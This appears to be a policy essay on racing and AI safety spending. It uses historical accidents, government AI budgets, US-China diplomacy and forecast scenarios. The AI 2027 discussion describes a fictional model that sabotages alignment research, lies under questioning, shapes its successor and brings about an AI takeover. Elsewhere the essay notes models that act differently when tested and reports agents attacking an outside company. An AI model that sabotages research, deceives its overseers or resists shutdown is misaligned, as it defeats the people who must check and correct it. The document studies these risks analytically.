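### Two fatal spacecraft in three months

On January 27, 1967, a fire killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA had filled their Apollo capsule with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, and the cabin contained a lot of flammable material. NASA's review board found that because the rocket held no fuel, planners had not classified the test as hazardous. The crew needed at least 90 seconds to open the hatch, which opened inward, and pressure from the fire held it shut. The board also criticized the wiring and quality control.

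NASA had enough money but was short of time. Its budget peaked in 1966 at nearly $6 billion, more than 4% of all federal spending, but President Kennedy had promised a Moon landing before the end of the decade. NASA had also flown earlier capsules filled with pure oxygen without a fire, which made the danger easy to overlook.

The Soviet program accepted more obvious risks. It launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1 on April 23, 1967, after all three uncrewed tests of the new Soyuz spacecraft had failed, one in an explosion on the launch pad. The craft had power and steering problems, and Komarov died on impact after its main parachute failed to come out.

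Both programs then slowed down and fixed their spacecraft. NASA installed a hatch that opened outward in seconds, removed flammable materials and mixed nitrogen into the cabin atmosphere used on the launch pad. Its next crewed flight lifted off on October 11, 1968, and the next crewed Soyuz followed 15 days later. Because both sides had stopped flying crews, neither fell far behind. But they had not agreed to pause together, and the shared pause depended on two disasters happening within three months.

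Competitive pressure soon returned. In December 1968, NASA sent astronauts around the Moon on only the second crewed Apollo flight, partly because it feared the Soviets would get there first. In 1971, three Soviet cosmonauts died when their Soyuz lost its air during the return. They wore no pressure suits because three people in suits would not fit. Afterward the Soviet program cut Soyuz crews to two so that they could wear suits.

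Secrecy may have made the first disaster more likely. In March 1961 a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died in a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber, and the Soviet government concealed it until the 1980s. NASA might have taken the fire as a warning had it known, although it already knew of oxygen fires in American test chambers and had not changed the capsule. Sharing a safety lesson gives a rival little advantage, but a developer that reports an accident also reveals what it was doing.

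### The jet that needed no simulator

Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with more efficient engines, in December 2010. Boeing had been considering an entirely new plane. When American Airlines, a loyal customer, prepared to buy hundreds of Airbus jets in 2011, Boeing decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead. The larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed it down.

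MCAS took its reading from one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. When that sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the software repeatedly forced the nose down until the planes crashed. In September 2020, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee published an investigation that found production pressure had jeopardized safety. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

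Having the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software read both angle-of-attack sensors would have cost Boeing very little. Pilot training was the expensive part. Airlines wanted a plane their 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required it. Mentioning MCAS prominently could have led to that requirement, and Boeing got the FAA to agree to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

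Paying the same $1 million on each of the roughly 5,000 MAX jets on order would have cost Boeing about $5 billion. By January 2020, Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost more than $18 billion. On these figures, the promise made financial sense only if the chance of a grounding was below about 27%. Boeing might also have lost orders to Airbus, which would raise that threshold.

The FAA did not prevent the second crash either. After the first, it estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. When the planes returned to service in late 2020, MCAS compared readings from both sensors, and pilots had to train in a simulator. Congress also tightened the rules on employees who certify planes on the FAA's behalf.

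### One person behind the wheel

Uber was much further behind its rival Waymo. In March 2018 The New York Times reported, from internal documents, that Uber's cars were struggling to drive 13 miles in Arizona without a human taking over. Waymo had reported an average of about 5,600 miles between takeovers in California. The two companies counted takeovers differently, but not differently enough to explain the gap. Uber spent $457 million in 2018 on research into self-driving and other new technologies, so it could afford safety staff.

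On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software could classify someone as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time lost track of where she was heading. Uber had also built in a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid false alarms, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

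The human backup also failed, because the operator was looking at a phone that was streaming a television show. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, though the second person had mainly recorded data. The company had no safety division or formal safety plan. NTSB investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate oversight as a contributing factor. They also criticized Arizona for not supervising the tests enough.

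Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, lower speeds and a plan for managing safety. Two years later it sold its self-driving unit. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company.

The Uber case closely resembles the situation of a developer that relies on people to catch misbehaving AI agents. The operator had to do nothing for hours and then react within seconds, which people are bad at. Anthropic's reviewers have an easier task because automated systems choose what to show them. But those systems can fail the way Uber's software did, by classifying a danger as harmless.

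### How the vaccine race kept its trials

The COVID-19 vaccine race had more competitors, more money and a stronger reason to hurry than any of the other races except the one for the atomic bomb. Its leading companies still completed large trials, with about 44,000 people in Pfizer and BioNTech's and about 30,000 in Moderna's. Both final-stage trials started on July 27, 2020, and US regulators authorized the two vaccines a week apart in December.

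Covid-19 vaccine developers saved time by overlapping steps that companies normally take in sequence. They combined early and later trial stages and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. A failed vaccine would have meant throwing the doses away, so governments took on much of that risk. The US government put about $955 million into Moderna's vaccine development and agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorized their vaccine.

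The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, wanted a Covid-19 vaccine to prevent at least half of cases. In October 2020 it added that companies should follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose. This rule made authorization before the November election practically impossible, and the White House reportedly resisted it. But it applied to every company, so none fell behind its competitors by waiting. Nine vaccine makers had also pledged in September not to seek approval before large trials showed that their products worked.

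The companies also paused trials when they saw a possible problem. AstraZeneca's US trial stopped for more than six weeks after a participant fell ill, and Johnson & Johnson's stopped for 11 days. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020 after testing it on 76 people. A later, larger trial reported good results, though outside scientists questioned the data. The Russian government could not have known in August that the vaccine would work. The US and Russian governments both wanted to be first, so competition alone can't explain the difference.

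Fear of lawsuits can't explain it either, because US law shielded the companies from most claims over vaccine injuries. The trials were also too small to reliably detect rare side effects. If a side effect affects one recipient in 100,000, a trial that vaccinates 22,000 people has only about a 20% chance of including even one case. Regulators found the rare blood clots linked to two of the vaccines only after millions of people had received them. They could then restrict those vaccines, but an AI system is harder to restrict once thieves have copied its weights.

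### What carries over to AI research labor?

Most of the safety measures these competitors skipped, such as a better hatch, a second sensor reading, a second person in the car and remote handling of plutonium, would each have cost a tiny fraction of the program's budget. The competitors skipped them because they took time, threatened a sales promise or seemed unnecessary. Alignment research may need a large share of a developer's research compute, which the developer also needs to compete. If programs skipped safety measures that cost so little, developers should be more tempted to skip alignment research that takes 20% of their research compute.

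Boeing and Uber were both catching up, which fits the weak laboratory evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind. NASA and Los Alamos fit it less well, because both were ahead of their rivals or level with them. Their people seem to have been driven more by a deadline and by habits that had worked so far.

The vaccine approach only partly applies to AI. A developer could test alignment methods on small models while it prepares its next large training run, as OpenAI did in August 2026. But both activities use the same scarce chips, whereas vaccine factories took little away from the trials. A trained AI model can also do harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, while stored vaccine doses can't hurt anyone before the results arrive.

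In all four races with fatal accidents, investigators had obvious evidence, such as wreckage, flight recorders or a body, and could trace each death to a cause within months. An agent that quietly does poor alignment research leaves no comparable evidence. The Los Alamos physicists could also trust their radiation counters when they were switched on, but a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

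Outside authorities mattered in the three most recent cases. The FDA could refuse to authorize a vaccine, the FAA could ground a plane, and NTSB investigators could obtain Uber's data and publish their findings without Uber's approval. Embedded evaluators at AI developers have none of these powers, and in 2026 Anthropic could redact METR's evidence. The 737 MAX shows that formal powers aren't enough if the regulator relies on the company's own employees.

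The earlier races also had an end. Apollo's schedule pressure ended when astronauts landed on the Moon, and a vaccine maker could stop hurrying once it had authorization and enough doses. A frontier developer that finishes one model starts the next, so it has no natural pause to catch up on postponed safety work.

### Races without famous disasters

These cases are a biased sample because people write investigations about disasters. Airbus competed in the same race as Boeing, and no design flaw in the A320neo caused a comparable disaster. Waymo was testing cars in the Phoenix area at the same time as Uber without killing anyone. Both companies were careful, and both did well commercially. Nobody has counted the races in which every competitor was careful, so the five cases can't establish how often competition reduces safety.

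Records of nuclear accidents offer a less biased test, because specialists have tried to list every accidental chain reaction in the plants that processed uranium and plutonium in the United States, Russia, Britain and Japan. They found 22, none of them in the first decade, when the plants handled small quantities. Around 1960, at the height of the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union each had about one a year, after both had expanded production faster than their precautions. The rate then dropped to about one every ten years.

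The accident rate fell while the arms race was still going on. Soviet plants had originally used tanks of dangerous shapes to maximize production, but had replaced more than 95% of them by 1968. Managers in both countries paid for specialists, safer tanks and more experiments. Lower production probably also helped, since the United States stopped enriching uranium for weapons in 1964. Still, both rivals learned to spend more on safety without any agreement, though it took more than a dozen accidents, each small enough for the plant to survive.

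## Would governments in a security race spend more on safety than companies?

The governments behind those nuclear plants had no shareholders, and both eventually paid for safer equipment. Some people who distrust AI companies under competition want a government to run the most advanced AI research itself. The United States had no such project in early December 2026, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of arguments about how a state would behave and of what governments already fund and say.

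### The case for a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, made the best-known case for a government-led AI project in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would take charge of superintelligence research by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading developers to merge more or less voluntarily and the government to direct them through defense contracts or a joint venture, without literally nationalizing them.

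Aschenbrenner argues that AI companies are startups with the usual commercial incentives, and that competition could push all of them to race through the most dangerous period. They might want to use some of America's lead over China for safety work, but none can do so unless the others join in. A merged project could do it without anyone else's agreement. He also thinks that no private company can keep out Chinese spies, and a developer loses its lead once its model weights are stolen, so it has no extra time for safety work.

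In the 2013 race model, a leader's time on safety is its lead divided by its enmity, up to full safety, so a merger of American developers could matter a lot. At an enmity of 0.5, a three-month lead over another American developer gives six months of safety work. After a merger, the nearest rival would be Chinese, and because Chinese models trail by about seven months, the merged project would do 14 months of safety work at the same enmity. Even at an enmity of 1, it would do seven. In this model, the merger helps as long as the merged project keeps that lead over China.

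A state also has no customers, so in the earlier 100-unit example, it could give some of the 50 units that served customers to alignment research without losing revenue. It could order that a set share go to safety, and its inspectors could read every job log without a company redacting their findings. But a government could also impose such orders on private developers by law, without owning the research.

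### Why a state might do worse

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which the research organization Forethought published in 2024, is the most careful argument on the other side. Forethought thinks a single project would reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can also compete and regulation could reduce racing among several companies. Merging the companies would also remove some benefits of competition, since rivals scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research partly to look more responsible.

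It is unclear how a merger would affect the race with China. Pooling Western compute should speed up the merged project and lengthen its lead. But China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps faster, and by trying harder to steal the weights. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project. In the race model, a government with an enmity of 1 does less safety work than the separate companies in the example once its lead falls below six months. A government with a seven-month lead would reach that point after losing just over one month.

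Forethought also argues that if a government justifies the merger by the need to beat China, its leaders will find it harder to slow down, even with a longer lead. I think this is the most important objection, because a merger helps safety only if someone is willing to spend the lead on it. The leader in the race model uses up its whole lead, but a state may want to keep its lead for military reasons. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that American developers had to stay ahead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

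Military uses could also absorb the compute that customers no longer need. Aschenbrenner himself expects the first priority to be countermeasures against new weapons, such as stealthy drone swarms that could attack a nuclear deterrent. He worries about the trade-off, and imagines officials with ambiguous alignment results who are considering a three-month delay when they learn from intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He isn't confident that a government would handle this well, but he thinks startups would probably do worse.

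Secrecy would make mistakes harder to catch, as it did in the Manhattan Project. Employees of AI companies signed petitions and resigned in public in 2026, but Aschenbrenner's project would vet its researchers, monitor them constantly and limit their freedom to leave. With no competing project in the West, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice that something was wrong. Forethought's best guess is that centralization would be bad overall, mostly because one project closely tied to the government would concentrate power and make a coup easier, but it considers the question very uncertain.

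Several governments could instead run a project together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this option, and the note that drafts a treaty for it tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable. The note is unfinished, and there are no plans to continue it. In a joint project, more people could object to a reckless decision, but the governments would have to agree on who controls the result.

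### What governments pay for AI safety

The United States tests advanced models through a small Commerce Department office, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (November 8, 2026). The British institute's budget would therefore be about $80 million a year.

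Britain also pays for alignment research outside government. In July 2025 the UK government launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund, and Amazon offered researchers up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. By February 2026 the government said the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so a developer was providing about a fifth of the money in one of the main public alignment funds.

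| Money | Amount | Date or period | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, United States | $10 million | Per year, as of November 2026 | Testing models |
| AI Security Institute, UK | About $80 million | Per year, as of November 2026 | Testing models and safety research |
| Alignment Project, UK-led | £27 million | Total by February 2026 | Grants for alignment research |
| US pledge for AI in science | $5 billion | July 2026 | Using AI in government-backed research |
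| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | First half of 2026 | All uses, including customers |

The Indian Express reported Anthropic's figure from the company's prospectus. At that rate, Anthropic spent the equivalent of CAISSI's annual budget on computing roughly every five hours. If a third of the money had paid for research (an assumption) and 6% of that had gone to safety, Anthropic would have spent about $180 million on safety compute in six months, 36 times what CAISSI received over the same period. CAISSI's whole budget would also pay for only 25 people at an assumed cost of $400,000 each, while Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security in one summer.

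Governments find money for AI when they want to. The U.S. government pledged $5 billion for scientists to use AI while total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That is 500 times CAISI's yearly budget.

These budgets are weak evidence about a state project, because governments now leave most safety work to the companies and act only as outside testers. A government that owned the models would have to pay for all the safety work. Intelligence agencies may also do related work that no public budget shows. Still, a government that considered alignment urgent could have multiplied CAISSI's budget by ten by spending a fiftieth of the science pledge.

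Some lawmakers want to spend more. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to write the office into law and authorize its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. Congress would still have to provide the money separately. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the office more money and support.

### Washington in autumn 2026

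In April 2026 the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The office stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the office to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff could now alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the office more money. The office may have stopped publishing because staff were leaving and nobody was permanently in charge. But people who fear secrecy in a state project would expect the same result, and CAISI doesn't even own the models.

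The president's main policy was voluntary. On September 29, Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and later reports describe four layers in the one-page document. Companies will monitor models, both in training and in use, for dangerous abilities and unauthorized access to computer systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, an external auditor will check the company, and an independent committee of the board will review compliance.

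None of the four layers sets a minimum budget or share of compute. The Accord could increase spending on monitoring and evaluation, but it gives developers no new reason to do more alignment research. On December 3 the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They said only that they "will aim" to hold the board review by that date, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

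Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it started work in mid-October and told developers to report incidents. With a 120-day deadline, its report to the president should arrive around mid-February 2027. Under a charter reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it will consider whether the law should require developers to notify the government about hacking and security breaches, and the consequences of too much regulation. Democrats objected that a task force can't replace enforceable safeguards.

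Trump has refused to slow development. He opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also told Asia-Pacific leaders at their November summit in Shenzhen that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A state project under his administration would probably be ordered to go faster.

Voters can change a government's priorities more easily than a company's. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67, so Wiblin suggests putting CAISSI's funding into bills that a president can hardly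 refuse to sign, such as the annual defense bill.

He also thinks another incident as shocking as the Hugging Face attack could make politicians 10 or 100 times more willing to act. But public anger may not increase research budgets. On the ChinaTalk podcast in September, the writer Jasmine Sun said people want the companies under control but have no opinion about funding the testing office.

### What China spends and what the two governments discuss

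No figure for Chinese state spending on AI safety is comparable with the American and British ones. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the Western institutes. The association is a network of existing universities and research organizations, so money for safety is probably scattered through its members' budgets. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi Jinping told Trump in November 2026 that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. Neither statement shows how a Chinese state project would divide its compute between safety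 and other work.

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said the talks would cover best practices for testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in control (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Sharing tests would improve safety, and neither side would lose much of its lead.

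In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this. Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on advanced chips for China. One government could learn through the incident channel that the other has lost control of a model, but not whether the other has slowed its research, which each would need to know before slowing its own.

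### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published an estimate suggesting that China would not carry on at the same speed and overtake the United States if American developers slowed down. Officials who oppose slowing down assume that it would. The estimate's main idea is "drafting", in which Chinese developers save effort by following American ones, as a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another.

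Chinese developers can draft behind American ones through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They also copy methods that Americans have already proved, and buy training data and practice tasks months later at a much lower price. ChinaTalk cites the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, which estimates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. By itself this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead, but IFP thinks distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the seven-month lag that Epoch AI measures, which lends the estimate some support, though evidence on distillation is scarce.

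Epoch AI measures the lag from public releases. ChinaTalk adds about two months because American developers often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. It also estimates that drafting as a whole is worth more than the 6.5 months from distillation alone.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much lead a developer would lose by doing more safety work. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months of lead, if all four count equally. A developer that raised its safety share from 6% to 30% of research compute would cut its capabilities compute by about a quarter and lose about six weeks of lead. If it halved its capabilities compute, it would lose just over three months. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limits on compute would use up part of the American lead but probably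 not all of it. By the arithmetic above, merging three equal American developers would add about five months of lead, before any loss to bureaucracy.

This rule treats the six weeks as a one-time loss. If progress is instead proportional to compute, the same developer falls behind by about three months every year, and a seven-month lead lasts a little over two years. The actual loss depends on how much progress comes from larger training runs, which a developer can catch up on, and how much from accumulated discoveries, which it can't recover as easily. Even the pessimistic estimate leaves time for a window of a year or two, unless AI research speeds up sharply in the meantime.

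A slower leader also gives its followers less to copy. ChinaTalk applies this to a second policy, in which American developers keep building at full speed but hold each model back for an extra six months of testing. Chinese developers would get new models to learn from about six months later, so the gap might barely change. Because research continues during the delay, this policy gives alignment researchers time with a finished model but no extra compute.

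The estimate could be wrong if Chinese developers depend less on American models than it assumes. ChinaTalk doubts that they make up for scarce chips with cleverer methods, because developers with more compute can run more experiments. American developers are trying to block distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around the blocks. If the measures worked, China's lag would grow toward 13 months, but the United States would lose its lead faster during a slowdown, because slowing down would hold China back less.

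Theft would change the calculation more. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. If it is, the US lead in finished models may last only as long as it takes to steal them, and slowing down would give up little of that lead. This is a reason to spend on security early, as Aschenbrenner wants, whether a company or a government runs the research.

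The seven-month average also hides differences between skills. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese developers have drawn most on American work, and come closest to the American frontier, in coding by AI agents. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models, about 13 million of them in a campaign by MiniMax that focused on agent coding. In September it reported another campaign, by Alibaba, of 151 million exchanges. Such copying is harder to block in coding, because an agent's actions stay visible even when a developer hides its reasoning, and anyone can check the code by running it. Agents that code well also do much of the work of AI research. If the American lead in agent coding were three months, the six-week delay from a 30% safety share would use up half of it.

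## How do AI scenarios depict the choice between racing and shifting AI labor to alignment?

As far as outsiders know, no developer has yet faced the hardest version of this choice, in which researchers suspect that their best AI model is sabotaging alignment research while a rival is close behind. Forecasters have instead described it in fictional scenarios that specify who sees the evidence, who decides and what happens to the chips, so readers can dispute each step. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (2026) describes scenarios as tools for "pressure-testing assumptions". Scenarios illustrate how an outcome could come about but aren't evidence of how likely it is, so a scenario with one good ending and one bad ending doesn't imply even odds.

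### The vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American developer, OpenBrain. Its main rival is DeepCent, which leads a nationalized Chinese project. By September 2027, hundreds of thousands of copies of OpenBrain's Agent-4 model do most of the company's research and run its cybersecurity.

Agent-3, an older model that helps monitor Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so the copies may have been deliberately doing the work badly. Probes of Agent-4's internals also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover during unrelated tasks. Each anomaly could have an innocent explanation, but together they look like sabotage.

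The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind. Then someone leaks the team's memo to The New York Times, and the government, which also fears OpenBrain's growing power, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. As a compromise, the chief executive suggests adding safety training and monitoring while continuing at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending, and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

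The two endings of AI 2027 start from the same evidence, lead and committee, and differ because two committee members vote differently. The decisive assumption is whether a majority believes an ambiguous warning. In the 2013 race model, by contrast, a leader with a given lead and level of enmity always chooses the same level of safety. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment. Much of that pressure came from the leak, without which the company's leaders might have decided alone.

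### What each ending does with researchers and chips

In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain revises Agent-4's written rules and retrains it a little. The warning signs disappear, but the underlying problem remains, and Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4's goals. OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers on the project, plus many copies of Agent-3 that can code experiments quickly. But the researchers can't trust Agent-3 to tell a good solution from one that only looks good, so human judgment limits the pace. In November, China offers major concessions in exchange for a pause. The US president, whose country now leads by three months, refuses. AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030.

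Romeo Dean, one of the coauthors, estimated how such a company would use its compute in 2024, in 2026 and in the last quarter of 2027 if OpenBrain races.

| Use, as a share of all compute | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027, racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running research agents | 1% | 4% | 6% |
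| Customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, assigns alignment 5% of the compute for training data, experiments and agents in 2024, and 3% from 2026. That is 1.3% of all compute in 2024, 0.9% in 2026 and 1.9% in late 2027. Because the company's total compute grows 60-fold, alignment gets about 90 times as much in late 2027 as in 2024. The extra compute doesn't help in the race ending, because it can't supply judges whom the researchers trust.

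Dean calls this part of his forecast a best guess, and early figures from real developers are higher. If research compute includes training runs, his alignment share for 2026 is about 1.3%, while Anthropic put safety work at 6% for one week that July. Anthropic's figure also includes interpretability and evaluation tests, which may explain some of the gap. For monitoring, Dean assumed a cheap model would check half of what the company's models read and write, adding about 5% to the compute for that work. OpenAI's August 2026 monitoring system added about 20% for the work it covered.

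In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate. It then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, increasing its alignment expertise about fivefold. They question isolated older versions of Agent-4 about its past research. Because the copies can no longer agree on a story, they tell contradictory lies, which persuade OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

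The researchers try dozens of approaches and put the most effort into readable reasoning. They build a new model, Safer-1, that has to reason in English, and avoid training its thoughts to look nice. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can see it plotting. Because of these safety measures, it speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Its successor, Safer-2, is aligned and by January 2028 roughly matches what Agent-4 could do in October. The detour has therefore set OpenBrain back about three months, one more than its lead.

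OpenBrain recovers only because the president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of its five nearest American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's share. The rivals' leaders cooperate in return for places in the merged project, which is close to the state project Aschenbrenner proposed.

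Even this ending makes alignment the priority for only a few months. In April 2028, DeepCent is close again, so OpenBrain builds a superintelligence even though some of its researchers ask for more time. AI systems wrote most of the argument that it is safe. The superintelligence turns out to be aligned, but the researchers had no reliable way to know that beforehand.

### Where 2026 departed from the script

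Some of the scenario's assumptions now look doubtful. In 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain. By early 2026 several American companies were competing for the lead, so the AI Futures Project wrote a variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two rivals trail by one month. A three-month detour into alignment work would then put the careful company behind both, probably before any government could merge the companies. Chinese developers trailed by about seven months in Epoch AI's measure, rather than the two months the original scenario assumed.

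The variant also drops the assumption that OpenBrain could simply switch Agent-4 off, on the grounds that such a capable and misaligned system might not "go down without a fight". The original scenario is also optimistic in having the sabotage caught. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would catch it, in which case there would be no vote.

The real warnings of 2026 were easier to believe than those in AI 2027. OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company, so nobody had to infer the attack from odd test scores. OpenAI also had less to give up by acting on the warnings. It could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra and keep using the previous model, while OpenBrain had to give up the system that did most of its research. The 2026 record is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would vote on a system like Agent-4.

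Disputes over ambiguous evidence have already begun. Google DeepMind concluded that two of its Gemini 4 models were "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm. Redwood Research replied in November 2026 that the company's reports don't demonstrate a low risk of losing control. Redwood also couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind intentionally trains on its models' written reasoning. The rescue in the scenario's slowdown ending depends on the developer not doing this. No outside body had a vote in the dispute. Under the White House Accord, a committee of the company's own board reviews its controls, so it would include no government officials, unlike the committee in the scenario.

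### Greenblatt's Plans A to D

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research ranks possible futures by how much political will there is to prevent misaligned AI from taking over. Greater political will allows more time for safety work.

| Plan | Who makes room for safety work | Time | Estimated takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | 7% |
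| B | The US government, by securing a lead | 1–3 years | Between A and D |
| C | The leading company, by spending its own lead | 2–9 months | Between A and D |
| D | A small team inside the company, with limited compute | Little or none | 45% |

Greenblatt adds a Plan E, with even less political will, and puts its risk at 75%. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay that relies on his estimates, describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. Under his earlier estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by 38 percentage points, or 84%, but he now expects a smaller reduction. These estimates are one researcher's judgments. Plan A also has more time, less racing and more people involved, so the 38-point reduction doesn't show how much shifting more AI labor to alignment would achieve alone.

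In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts in Plan D, with ten alignment researchers. After the vote to slow down, it uses up its lead, as in Plan C. The government then pools the country's compute, which is closer to Plan B. On this reading, a company that chooses Plan C with a short lead will soon need someone else to bring about Plan B.

Anthropic's behavior in late 2026 falls between Plans D and C. It moved well over a hundred people to safety work of all kinds, far more than Plan D's ten, but its six-week delay is shorter than Plan C's two-month minimum. The company has also published two scenarios for 2028 that depend on the size of the American lead over China. It argues that stricter controls on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. This is long enough for Plan B, but only if the leaders spend it on safety.

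### *AI 2040* and the deal with China

In *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project describes what it thinks should happen, whereas *AI 2027* tried to predict what would happen. In the *AI 2040* scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The ten-year delay matches Greenblatt's Plan A, and Tremlett (2026) lists Greenblatt as an author in a forum thread on *AI 2040*.

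In the deal described in hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the world pauses new training runs, probably by checking that chips only run existing models. Training resumes after long negotiations. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* explains that existing models keep serving customers and doing safety work while new frontier training is limited. But a strict ban on training would also stop alignment researchers from testing new training methods, unless the inspectors allowed small experiments.

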